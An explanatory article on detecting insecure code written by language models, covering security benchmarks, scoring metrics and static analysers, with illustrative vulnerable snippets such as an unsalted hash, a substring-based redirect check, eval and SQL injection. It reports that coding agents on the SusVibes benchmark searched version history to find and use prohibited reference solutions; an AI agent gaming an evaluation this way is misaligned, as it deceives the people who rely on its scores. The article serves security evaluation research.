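# Detecting unsafe code written by language models

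## What makes generated code unsafe and how a detector is scored

Detecting unsafe code written by language models means finding the programs a model produces that an attacker could exploit or that are themselves malicious. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge collections of text and source code to predict what comes next. Programmers now describe a function in plain English and get working code back, but model developers have paid less attention to whether that code is safe than to whether it works. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) observe in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* that developers seldom train code models with security as a benchmark. The usual benchmarks are collections like HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that tests only whether the code works.

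### How a model writes a program

A model writes code one token at a time. A token is a short run of characters, about four on average for Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside the programmer's editor. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, give a simple case: after `int main(int argc, char *` the likely next token is `argv`, because C programs so often continue that way. The model adds the token to the text, reads the longer text and predicts again, until it has a whole function. For a prompt $x$ and a program made of tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the probability of the program is the product of the steps:

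$$p(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(c_t \mid x, c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})$$

At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random in those proportions. If the model gives `sha256` a probability of 80% after `return hashlib.`, about one run in five will draw a different token, and everything written afterwards depends on that choice. A program takes hundreds of such draws, so the same prompt easily yields different programs. Raising a setting called temperature makes the less likely tokens more likely to be drawn. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) drew six programs per task from most of its models, three at temperature 0.2 and three at 0.8. Programs written for the same task can differ in correctness, style and security, so any claim about how safely a model handles a task is a claim about what share of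 its samples are safe.

The model produces the continuation that best fits the preceding code, and no part of this procedure selects for security. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that the best-fitting continuation need not be the best code by any other measure. Public repositories still contain programs that protect passwords with MD5, a broken algorithm, and models learn to suggest it. Sandoval and colleagues also describe a subtler case, in which an otherwise safe line that writes text into a block of memory becomes a vulnerability because the program has just released that block.

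### Flaws and malicious functionality

Take a function that prepares a user's password for storage:

```python
def hash_password(pw):
    return hashlib.sha256(pw.encode()).hexdigest()
```

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string called a digest. Computing the input from the digest is infeasible, so a website can store the digest instead of the password. The code above runs, returns the right digest and passes a unit test that compares the result with a known value.

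It is also insecure, because the same password always gives the same digest. An attacker can hash a dictionary of common passwords in advance and, after stealing the website's database, look the digests up. The standard remedy is a salt, which is random data, different for each user, that the program adds to the password before hashing. MITRE's *CWE-759*, the reference entry for this mistake, presents a salt as only a limited defense. A salt defeats the precomputed table, but an attacker targeting one person can still try enormous numbers of guesses if the hash is fast. The entry recommends functions such as bcrypt, scrypt and PBKDF2, which are designed to be slow to compute.

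The missing salt is an accidental flaw, which does no harm until somebody finds and exploits it. A hasher that uses bcrypt correctly but also sends each password to an outside server contains malicious functionality, which is code whose effect serves an attacker. This hasher does harm every time it runs, even though it would pass a test for salting.

A model can produce code that delivers an attack even when nobody asked for it. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a finding by the security researcher Lanyado that assistants invent the names of software packages, the ready-made components that programs download and use. Anyone can register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code, which developers then install when they follow the assistant's suggestion. The same line of generated code is a harmless error until someone registers the malicious package,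 after which it delivers an attack. Whether code is flawed or malicious therefore depends on its effect, which may not be clear from the program's text alone.

### Weakness numbers and the two kinds of test

Names for flaws come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. Each type has a number that serves only to identify it. For example, CWE-759 is hashing without a salt, and CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which text from a user ends up as part of a database command. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

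MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) describes a hierarchy of entries with four levels, from the abstract "pillar" through "class" and "base" to the specific "variant". The unsalted hash is a variant of CWE-916, password hashing with too little computational effort. Two tools can therefore report the same hashing code under different CWE numbers, and researchers have to decide whether a closely related entry counts as a match. Rahman and colleagues accept any finding from the right family of entries.

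A functional test runs the code and checks that it does what the task asked. A security test runs it on hostile input and checks for a particular weakness. Code can pass the first test and fail the second. In one task from the user study *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), participants had to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called `/safedir`. The assistant's code frequently checked only that the path began with `/safedir`. That function correctly opens `/safedir/notes.txt`, but it also accepts `/safedir/../secrets.txt`, which is outside the directory because the two dots mean "go up one level".

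Functional tests check how code handles ordinary requests, but most security flaws appear only with requests that an honest user would never make. Passing functional tests is therefore weak evidence that a program will pass security tests. Rahman and colleagues ran both kinds of test on code from 14 models and two coding agents. Of the 38,774 programs that passed every functional test, 14,495 (37%) failed a security test. They call these working but insecure programs "security hallucinations". Most of the programs came from open-weight models, and most of the tasks were in Python. For two strong commercial models, the share was 6% and 8%.

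For the password hasher, the functional and security tests can conflict. Rahman and colleagues' security test requires that two hashes of the same password differ, so a unit test that expects one fixed digest would reject the code that passes it. A better functional test would check that the right password is accepted and a wrong one is rejected. The security test also passes SHA-256 with a salt, though MITRE regards a salt on a fast hash as weak protection. In nearly all the research, "secure" means that the program passed the security tests written for it.

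Security tests alone are not enough either. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that a solution that does nothing avoids every weakness. The same program has to be tested for both functionality and security to distinguish useful secure code from code that does nothing.

### What developers notice

Outside research, functions rarely have security tests, because someone who already knows the weakness has to write them for each task. Without them, the only check is often the programmer's own reading of the code.

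In 2021 Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot on 89 scenarios in which a naive answer could contain a serious weakness, and judged about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable. They did not check whether the programs worked, and the figure applies to Copilot on deliberately risky tasks. A 2023 replication, cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, found that the insecure share had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

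Perry and colleagues then studied people, giving 33 participants an assistant built on Codex while 14 others worked without one. The assisted group wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, yet on average rated its answers as more secure on all five. In the database task, 36% of assisted participants left the code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. One assisted participant wrote tests for a message-signing function and saw them pass, but submitted an insecure answer.

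Pooled over all tasks, the assistant's effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.056), though later citations tend to treat it as settled. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 students writing C and found that critical security bugs were at most 10% more frequent with assistance. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, had 44 professional developers do one Java task with Copilot and another without. On the harder task, Copilot doubled the number of working programs, from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22. No program in either condition was fully secure. Most of the developers believed theirs was, although they knew that security would count, and Copilot made no significant difference to the security or to the belief. The most likely interpretation is that people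 overrate the security of working code with or without an assistant, and that assistants now give them much more working code.

### Scoring a detector

A detector tries to predict whether code would fail a security test that nobody has written. It uses the program and sometimes the model's token probabilities (its generation uncertainty). To score a detector, researchers run it on programs for which they do have security tests and count four outcomes. An insecure program is a hit if the detector flags it and a miss if it doesn't. A secure program that the detector flags is a false alarm. The fourth outcome is a secure program that the detector correctly leaves unflagged.

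The counts below are invented. They show the results of running one detector on 1,000 programs from each of two models. The detector catches 60% of insecure programs and wrongly flags 10% of secure ones.

| | Weaker model (300 insecure) | Stronger model (60 insecure) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 180 | 36 |
| Misses | 120 | 24 |
| False alarms | 70 | 94 |
| Secure programs let through | 630 | 846 |
| False-alarm rate | 70 of 700 = 10% | 94 of 940 = 10% |
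| Share of flags that are correct | 180 of 250 = 72% | 36 of 130 = 28% |
| Residual unsafe rate | 120 of 750 = 16% | 24 of 870 = 2.8% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of secure programs that the detector flags. The residual unsafe rate is the share of insecure programs among those it lets through, and for anyone about to run the code this is the number that counts. If a fraction $b$ of all programs is insecure, the detector catches a fraction $h$ of those, and its false-alarm rate is $f$, then

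$$\text{residual unsafe rate} = \frac{b(1-h)}{b(1-h) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

A detector that flags at random has $h = f$, and the formula returns $b$, so the filter discards programs without making the remaining code any safer. The residual rate alone is not enough to judge a detector, because it also depends on how often the model writes unsafe code. In the table, the residual rate falls from 16% to 2.8% because the model improved, while the detector stayed the same. The share of flags that are wrong also rose sharply, to nearly three in four, and a programmer who chases that many false alarms may well stop checking them.

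Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which a program is flagged as unsafe. A lower cut-off catches more unsafe programs but raises more false alarms. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises all cut-offs in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe program scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose three unsafe programs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The unsafe program scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

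AUROC is convenient because it does not depend on the share of unsafe programs, but it averages over cut-offs that no team would use. A detector can have a good AUROC and still catch few unsafe programs at a false-alarm rate that programmers would tolerate. Rahman and colleagues therefore also compare detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate of 12%.

The mixture of tasks can mislead more seriously. In the same experiments, the identity of the task explained 57% of the variance in whether a working program was insecure, and the identity of the model only 6%. A task's CWE number alone predicted insecurity with an AUROC of 0.77. A detector could match that score by recognising tasks that tend to produce insecure code, even if it couldn't tell secure programs from insecure ones written for the same task. Comparing programs within each task removes this advantage and is a harder, more informative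 test.

Errors in the security tests also affect all of these numbers. If a test misses a real vulnerability and a detector flags it, the detector's correct warning counts as a false alarm.

Someone first has to establish what counts as secure for the task, because a detector's hits and misses can't be identified until then. The detector can then score the code, and the team decides which scores mean accepting a program, rejecting it or sending it for repair. The team has to revisit all of these steps when it switches to a new model, because the share of unsafe programs and the kinds of mistakes in them both change. De Moura and colleagues followed 32 models over successive releases and found that the newest proprietary ones had regressed on memory and integer weaknesses. They advise developers to rerun security checks after every change of model.

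## Choosing tests that tell secure code from insecure code

A benchmark for secure code consists of a set of programming tasks and a procedure, called an oracle, for deciding whether an answer is secure. Researchers score a detector against the oracle's labels, so "this detector catches 60% of insecure programs" means that it catches 60% of the programs that failed one particular oracle. The same detector, run on the same programs, can score much better or worse under a different oracle.

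### Three sources of labels

Pattern matching is the easiest test to run. A static analyser such as GitHub's CodeQL searches source code for constructs that its rules mark as dangerous, and the benchmark counts a program as insecure if it finds one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, finds that most benchmarks still use static checks on single functions, one type of weakness (CWE) at a time. It concludes that much of the security they report reflects the checker rather than the code. De Moura and colleagues cite a study of Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and human readers found it in 74%.

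Human inspection is the natural standard for checking a tool, because a reader can notice a flaw that no rule describes. But it is slow, and someone has to read each new model's programs from scratch. Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) add in *TOSSS* that reviewers have their own biases. Some benchmarks use a language model instead of a human reviewer, which Damie and colleagues consider problematic when the goal is to measure how reliable language models are on security.

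Running the program on hostile input takes the most work at the start, since an expert has to write an attack for each task. After that, the test can label any number of programs. If a well-designed attack succeeds, the program is insecure, but a failed attack doesn't show that the program is secure, because a different attack might still work.

### A CWEval task from prompt to verdict

*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built around this kind of test, and several of the detection studies use it. In one task, a user supplies a web address, and the function must make sure the address is acceptable before the program redirects the browser there.

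The model receives a partial source file with the function's signature, a comment describing the intended behaviour and the imports it may use. It then writes the function body. The prompt makes clear that the address comes from a user but doesn't mention security. Peng and colleagues even avoid variable names containing "safe" or "unsafe", because they want to imitate a programmer who isn't thinking about attacks.

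The two solutions below are simplified illustrations, not the benchmark's own code. They treat `example.com` as the only trusted site.

```python
from urllib.parse import urlparse

def redirect_a(url):
    return url if "example.com" in url else ""

def redirect_b(url):
    host = urlparse(url).hostname or ""
    trusted = host == "example.com" or host.endswith(".example.com")
    return url if trusted else ""
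```

Both versions pass the functional test, which uses ordinary addresses. The function should return the address when given `https://example.com/help` and an empty string when given `https://other.org/`.

The security test then supplies an address such as `https://example.com.attacker.net/`, which belongs to `attacker.net`. `redirect_a` approves the address because the trusted name appears somewhere in it, so it fails the test. `redirect_b` extracts the host name first and rejects the address.

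CWEval includes an insecure and a secure reference solution for every task. The insecure one must pass all the functional tests but fail at least one security test, and the secure one must pass all the tests of both kinds. The pair shows that a working program can have the weakness and that a programmer can avoid it without losing functionality. It also helps check the tests, because an insecure reference that passed every security test would show that the tests miss the weakness, and a secure reference that failed a test would show that the test is too strict.

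An older benchmark, SecurityEval, used a CodeQL rule for the same task. The rule looks for addresses checked with `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`. Peng and colleagues show two insecure solutions that the rule catches, two slightly different insecure ones that it misses, and a secure one that it flags. These errors are plausible because `redirect_a` and `redirect_b` both look for one piece of text inside another, and their security depends on which text they search.

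Tests cannot detect every weakness by checking return values alone. For denial of service, CWEval sets a time limit and checks whether the program finishes. For memory errors in C, it compiles the program with a tool that reports illegal memory accesses as they happen. For SQL injection, it checks whether the data are still intact.

The benchmark has 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Many tasks are translations of one another, drafted by a language model and then corrected by people. There are fewer tasks than the 155 possible combinations of CWE and language, so a claim about one CWE in one language often rests on a single task. De Moura and colleagues made three minor fixes to the benchmark's tests before using it to compare 32 models.

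### SecCodePLT and SALLM

SecCodePLT is far larger. *SeCodePLT* (2024), the paper that introduced it under a different spelling, describes more than 5,900 samples in Python, C, C++ and Java, sorted into 44 CWE-based categories. People validated about 1,600 of them. A language model produced the rest from those by rephrasing the task description and making small changes to the code, such as renaming variables or reordering instructions. One original can yield up to ten samples. The developers kept a variation only if its vulnerable and patched versions both worked and only the patched one passed the security tests.

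Experts wrote the Python tasks by hand. The C and C++ tasks come from real projects with known vulnerabilities, so the security test can rebuild the project around the model's function and replay the input that triggered the original bug. The Java tasks come from Juliet, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable example programs. Each answer either doesn't work, works but is insecure, or works and is secure. For some CWEs, a static rule replaces the security test. One is CWE-338, the use of a predictable random number generator, which would be hard to recognise from a few outputs.

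SecCodePLT is somewhat less informative than its size suggests, because ten rewordings of one task don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence about how a model handles a weakness. Papers also use different portions of it. Rahman and colleagues ran 819 Python tasks, while others count 1,201 or 1,345, so two results "on SecCodePLT" may come from different sets of programs.

*SALLM* (Siddiq, Devareddy and Santos, 2023) contains 100 Python prompts covering 45 CWEs, based on Stack Overflow questions, MITRE's CWE entries and the documentation of two static analysers. Each prompt has an example of an insecure solution, a functional test and a security test. The benchmark also runs CodeQL.

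In the one task that their paper prints in full, the model has to write a web function that takes a username from a request and returns that person's GitHub profile. The insecure solution pastes the username straight into the address `https://api.github.com/users/`. The security test sends `../user/keys` as the username, and the two dots lead out of the `users` section to a part of GitHub's service that the function was not meant to reach.

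The printed test also shows how easily labels can be wrong. The prompt places the function at `/user_info`, but the tests send requests to `/github_info` and `/get_github_info`, so a program that followed the prompt would fail both tests. The security test also requires status code 200, which means success, so a secure program that rejected the hostile username with an error code would fail and be labeled insecure. The files that Siddiq and colleagues ran may differ from the listing, but anyone reusing a benchmark has good reason to read its tests first.

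| Benchmark | Size | Languages | CWEs | How it labels a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 119 tasks | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | 31 | Functional and security tests |
| SecCodePLT | over 5,900 samples | Python, C, C++, Java | 44 categories | Functional and security tests, static rules for some CWEs |
| SALLM | 100 tasks | Python | 45 | Functional and security tests, plus CodeQL |

### Choosing between two snippets

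TOSSS shows a model two versions of the same function, and the model answers A or B instead of writing code. The pairs come from the CVE database, a public list of vulnerabilities in actual products (CWE lists types of weakness). One version is from before the developers fixed a vulnerability and the other is from after. Damie and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 pairs in C and C++ and 500 in Java, once asking only for a choice and once asking for the more secure version.

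The score is the share of pairs in which the model picks the fixed version. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, as with AUROC. Both versions do the same job, so a model can't raise its score by recognising risky tasks.

TOSSS scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.89, and mentioning security raised the average by only two or three points. Recognising a fix shown next to the flaw is much easier than remembering to write it, so a model could score well and still leave the same check out of its own programs. Fixes also often add code. In the example that Damie and colleagues print, the fix is an extra condition, `src != NULL`, so a model that simply preferred the version with more checks would get that pair right. The scores are therefore more relevant to whether a model can review code than to how often it writes secure code.

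### From verdicts to scores

For benchmarks in which the model does write code, researchers draw several programs per task and count. Let $n$ be the number of programs for each of $T$ tasks. For task $i$, let $p_i$ be the number that pass the functional tests and $b_i$ the number that pass both the functional and the security tests. Peng and colleagues define

$$\text{func@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-p_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{func-sec@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-b_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

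The fraction in the first formula is the probability that $k$ programs, picked at random from the $n$, all fail the functional tests. One minus the fraction is the probability that at least one of them passes. The second formula gives the probability that at least one of them both passes and is secure.

De Moura and colleagues add two measures that they take from earlier work by Cannavale and colleagues. The functionality-security gap is the difference between the two scores, and the conditional vulnerability rate (CVR) is the insecure share of working programs:

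$$\text{gap}(k) = \text{func@}k - \text{func-sec@}k$$

$$\text{CVR} = 1 - \frac{b}{p}$$

Here $p$ and $b$ are the sums of $p_i$ and $b_i$ over whichever tasks are of interest, such as all those for one CWE.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a single task, of which 80 work and 60 both work and are secure. For $k=1$ the scores are 0.80 and 0.60, so the gap is 0.20. The CVR is 20/80, or 0.25. For $k=2$,

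$$\text{func@}2 = 1-\frac{\binom{20}{2}}{\binom{100}{2}} = 1-\frac{190}{4950} \approx 0.96, \qquad \text{func-sec@}2 = 1-\frac{\binom{40}{2}}{\binom{100}{2}} = 1-\frac{780}{4950} \approx 0.84$$

The gap has shrunk to 0.12, although the programs are the same, because a second attempt gives the model another chance to produce a secure program. The CVR doesn't involve $k$, so it stays at 0.25.

The higher score at $k=2$ helps only someone who can tell which of the two programs is secure. A developer who runs the functional tests and picks at random among the working programs still gets an insecure one a quarter of the time. Func-sec@1 is the relevant number for a developer without a detector. Func-sec@$k$ for larger $k$ is closer to an upper limit on what a perfect detector could achieve by choosing among $k$ programs.

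### Code that does nothing

Code that does nothing passes every security test in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents. This distorts any evaluation that measures security on one set of tasks and functionality on another, as was usual for years.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) audited four methods for making models write safer code in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (also titled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*). They ran functional tests and security checks on the same programs. In one case, a model's original answer worked but let a user reach files outside the intended directory. With one of the methods applied, the model produced only an import and an empty function, which a security check alone would pass. The methods often deleted the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task, and many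 of them made the underlying model worse when security and functionality were measured together.

Peng and colleagues found the same thing with SafeCoder, one of the four methods. SafeCoder's own evaluation, on separate benchmarks, had found much more secure code and no loss of functionality. On CWEval, the share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that worked and were secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. The functionality-security gap halved, from 17 points to 8, because the model wrote half as much working code. The CVR implied by these numbers barely moved, from 55% to 52%, so the model hadn't learned much about writing secure code. The gap alone would make this look like a great success, so anyone who reports it should also report func@$k$, as de Moura and colleagues do.

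The first SALLM results contain a milder version of the problem. StarCoder had the worst functional scores but also the lowest rate of vulnerable code, and Siddiq and colleagues describe its output as more secure. Broken code offers fewer opportunities for attack, so the low rate could easily be a side effect of the functional failures.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) changed the labelling rule so that a SALLM program counts as secure only if it also passes the functional tests. Programs that do nothing no longer count as secure, but "not secure" now covers both exploitable programs and harmless ones that don't work. A detector's score against these labels therefore improves when it flags ordinary bugs. The cleanest comparison for a security detector uses only working programs, labelled by the security test.

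Dai and colleagues prefer to give partial credit. Their score, SAFE, is zero for an insecure program and $(e^{c}-1)/(e-1)$ for a secure one, where $c$ is the share of unit tests that it passes. A secure program that passes half its tests gets 0.38. They argue, reasonably, that such a program is still useful to a developer who can add the missing lines. But a useless secure program also gets some credit whenever the unit tests are easy to pass by accident.

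A judgment that code works is only as reliable as the functional tests behind it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) notes that EvalPlus added many generated inputs to HumanEval and exposed solutions that the original tests had wrongly accepted. It also notes that label errors are common in benchmark test sets and can change which model ranks first.

### Tests that demand too much

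Some security tests enforce a requirement that the prompt never states. The problem is worst for CWE-770, the use of memory or other resources without a limit. Rahman and colleagues report that 98% of their tasks for this weakness check for a limit that the prompt doesn't mention. A model might write a sensible function that accepts a list of any length and fail because the test requires the function to reject long lists.

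A model asked to answer yes or no to whether a program was vulnerable had an AUROC of 0.16 on these tasks. A score so far below the 0.5 expected from guessing usually means that the labels follow a rule that isn't visible in the code. A researcher who breaks a detector's results down by CWE and finds an AUROC this low for one of them should read the prompts for that CWE.

It is not obvious how many security requirements a prompt should state. CWEval deliberately leaves security out of its prompts, and a benchmark that stated every requirement would only measure whether models follow instructions. Wu and colleagues report that agents almost never defend against weaknesses whose remedy is an unstated policy, such as which data to withhold from a response, and they consider this a real failing of the agents. The most defensible rule is that a prompt may omit requirements a competent programmer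 could work out, but should state those that nobody could. For example, a programmer can infer from the words "user-provided address" that some addresses are dangerous, but has no way to infer a maximum of 1,000 items.

A test can also be too specific to one fix. Developers who fix a vulnerability tend to write a test for their own fix, and that test may reject a different fix that works just as well. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write tests that check the effect of an attack. For unauthorised access, for example, a program passes whether it refuses the request or redirects the visitor. For a malicious script in a web page, the program can neutralise the script in any way, as long as no script ends up in the page. On tasks that already had human-written security tests, the new tests reduced the rate at which secure programs wrongly failed by 83%.

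A benchmark's two reference solutions cannot reveal this kind of error. They show only that the test separates those two programs, and the secure one usually contains the fix the test's author had in mind. A better check is to write several secure solutions that work in different ways and see whether they all pass.

### Tests that demand too little

The opposite error is a test that insecure code can pass. Wu and colleagues took vulnerabilities from a collection called CVE-Factory, but five security experts examined its tests and judged them unfit for grading. Many of the tests checked the source text instead of running the program, so an insecure solution could sometimes pass just because it contained particular comments. The experts, working with a coding agent, rewrote the tests for every selected vulnerability. They also added a control in which the vulnerable program, with the lines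 of the real fix pasted in as comments, must still fail. This control takes little work and would expose any security test that only matches patterns in the source text.

Even a sound test covers only the weakness it targets. A redirect function can pass the CWEval test above and still write the user's address unfiltered into a log file, which could let an attacker forge entries. *SeCodePLT* reports that its Python tests execute 91% of the lines of code on average, but running a line on harmless input may not show what it does under attack.

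Comparing the tests with other methods can show what the tests leave out. Dai and colleagues used three static analysers and two language models and found that no single tool covered every type of weakness. They estimated that CodeQL misses more than 20% of vulnerabilities in generated code.

Dai and colleagues' main example shows how much judgement such an estimate requires. The task was to run a user-provided backup script and log the result. The generated program runs the script without checking it for malicious commands, which they count as a command injection that CodeQL missed. But the task requires every working solution to run the script. Whether the program is insecure depends on who is allowed to supply the script, which the task description doesn't specify. Some of the disagreement between oracles arises because tasks leave the attacker undefined, and better tools won't remove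 it. CWEval prevents much of this disagreement by stating which values come from a user.

Audits of the older CyberSecEval benchmark, whose tasks come from public code that a static detector had flagged, found more basic problems. Peng and colleagues reran the benchmark's own analyser on its 1,916 vulnerable samples, and it flagged only 562 of them because many were incomplete fragments. *SeCodePLT* used a language model to judge whether the Python tasks were relevant to security, and about a third were not. Of 30 prompts meant to test for predictable random numbers, only four described a situation in which predictability would matter. An "insecure" label means little when security doesn't matter to the task.

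### Memorised and retrieved answers

CWEval, SecCodePLT and SALLM are public, so newer models may have been trained on their tasks, tests and reference solutions. A model that has memorized the secure solutions will look safer than it is on unfamiliar work. Dai and colleagues left SecurityEval out of their study partly for this reason, since its examples come from MITRE's web pages.

Memorized code can also make a model look worse. Wu and colleagues had experts read 120 failed attempts by coding agents on tasks derived from real projects. Some agents had reproduced the project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability. The resulting code is insecure, but this kind of failure may not predict what the same agent does on a project it has never seen.

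The obvious check is to compare results on public and private tasks. Rahman and colleagues wrote 16 tasks that were not public at the time, but they mostly report the results together with those from CWEval, and 16 tasks would be too few to settle the matter. The rewordings in SecCodePLT are meant to create samples that no model has seen, but they keep the same logic under new names, so a model that has learned the original may well recognise the reworded version.

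Agents that can search their environment can find the reference solution without having memorized it. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 runs on SusVibes, a benchmark of real Python projects, with the project's history and the internet left accessible. In 16% of the runs, the agent found and used the reference solution, although the prompt prohibited it. For one model, the figure was 40%. Most of these agents searched the project's version history, and some found a copy of the finished package among the installed software. Hiding only the relevant parts of the history did not stop them, so Wang and colleagues deleted all of it, removed the installed copies, and blocked internet access.

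The published fixes used in TOSSS may already be in a model's training data. An automated pipeline produces the benchmark's pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, so a tester can replace them with pairs from vulnerabilities disclosed after the training data ends. Hand-written benchmarks are harder to update because an expert must write the attack for each new task.

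## Scanning generated code with static analysers

A static analyser applies reusable rules, so it can scan any program a model produces, usually within seconds, without anyone writing security tests for that program. Many teams already run analysers on human-written code, in their editors and during code review. Running the same tools on generated code takes less effort than any other available filter.

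### Matching patterns and tracking data

The simplest analysers look for constructs that are usually dangerous. Bandit, an open-source tool for Python, parses a program into a tree of its calls and assignments and runs a set of small checks on the tree. Semgrep covers many languages, and its rules resemble the code they match. For example, the pattern `eval(...)` matches any call to `eval`, a Python function that runs a piece of text as code:

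```python
def calculate(expression):
    result = eval(expression)
    return result
```

The function returns 4 when a user enters `2 + 2`, but it would also run a command to delete files if a user entered one. The rule flags the second line. It would flag the same line in a program that passes only text written by the programmer, because it doesn't check where the text comes from.

GitHub's CodeQL takes the origin of the text into account. It converts the source code into a database that records how values move through the program, and each rule is a query on that database. A typical query lists the places where untrusted data enters (sources) and the calls where such data could do damage (sinks), then searches for a path between them:

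```python
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

Suppose a program reads `name` from a web request, puts it into the string `query`, and passes `query` to `execute`, which runs it as a database command. CodeQL follows the text from `name` through `query` to `execute` and reports SQL injection (CWE-89). A pattern that matched only the call to `execute` could not distinguish this program from the many secure programs that contain the same call.

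Data tracking also produces false alarms. The analyser doesn't run the program, so it has to allow for paths that data never takes in practice. *ZeroFalse* (2025) gives an example from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, in which a user's input appears to reach a database command through a variable called `bar`. The program's logic makes this harmless, but the analyser reports it anyway. The lists of sources and sinks also cause errors. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of FlowDroid, a mature tracking tool, in which fixed lists led to both false alarms and missed flaws.

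### Why a missing check is hard to match

Rules work well when the flaw is something in the code, like the call to `eval`. Rahman and colleagues argue that working but insecure programs more often lack something, such as a salt or a check on the input. The function below has this kind of flaw:

```python
def delete_account(account_id):
    accounts.remove(account_id)
    return "Account deleted"
```

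A function that deletes an account without checking that the person making the request owns it lets anyone who can call it delete anyone's account, even though no line is wrong in itself. A static analysis rule can't simply flag every such deletion, because the check may be in the code that calls the function, or the function may belong to a tool that only administrators can reach. Whoever writes the rule would have to know what the application is for.

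The unsalted password hasher is also hard to catch with a rule. SHA-256 is a poor way to store passwords, but programs also use it to check that downloads are intact, which it does well, so a rule that flagged every call would mostly raise false alarms. A rule that looked for variables named `password` would miss the same code with different names.

Data tracking catches some omissions. The SQL example lacks a step that keeps the user's text separate from the command, and CodeQL can find the flaw because a secure program would not have that path from the web request to the command. Data tracking doesn't catch the missing check in `delete_account`, because the account number has to reach the deletion whether or not the program checks who is asking.

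An analyser may lack a rule even where one is possible. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that CodeQL covered only some of the weaknesses under study. Dai and colleagues add that CodeQL's rules for the CWEs it does cover can be incomplete.

### Meta's Insecure Code Detector and CodeShield

*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's Insecure Code Detector, an analyser built specifically for code written by models. It has 189 rules covering 50 CWEs in eight languages. Some rules are regular expressions, which match text without parsing it, so the detector can scan the incomplete fragments that models often produce. The rules look for insecure practices, such as calling C's `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. A match doesn't establish that an attacker could exploit the program.

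Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 completions per language by hand to measure the detector's accuracy. They found that 96% of its flags were correct (its precision) and that it flagged 79% of the insecure completions (its recall). Across the whole benchmark, the detector flagged about 30% of the code from seven models. If the precision and recall hold there, about 36% of all the code was insecure, and discarding the flagged completions would reduce that share to about 11%, using very little computing time.

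CodeShield uses this detector to scan a model's output and block insecure code. According to Meta's *CodeShield* documentation, a fast first layer takes under 100 milliseconds and passes suspicious code to a more thorough second layer, which takes about 300 milliseconds. In Meta's own deployments, the first layer handles about 90% of inputs on its own. This keeps delays short, but the second layer can only remove false alarms, because code that the first layer wrongly clears never reaches it. CodeShield is now part of LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production.

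Later work has done little to check CodeShield's published accuracy. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) repeats the 96% and 79% figures and warns that CodeShield is "not a panacea", but recommends it wherever Meta's Llama models write production code. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) used CodeShield, CodeQL and Snyk Code to count vulnerabilities in generated C and C++, but didn't evaluate the scanners themselves.

### How much analysers miss

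Static analysers detect a much smaller share of weaknesses on other benchmarks. Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, gave Copilot 130 Python prompts covering 75 CWEs and read every answer, looking for the weakness that the prompt was meant to provoke. They found it in 96 answers (73.84%), while CodeQL reported it in 24 (18.46%) and Bandit in 14 (10.77%). For InCoder, an open-source model, manual review found 88 insecure answers, CodeQL found 20 and Bandit found 12.

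CodeQL caught at most a quarter of the flaws the human readers found, even though 36 of the prompts came from examples in CodeQL's own documentation. The comparison slightly favours the readers, because a tool's alarm counted only if its CWE number matched the prompt's. The readers also knew which weakness to look for and didn't confirm their judgements by attacking the programs.

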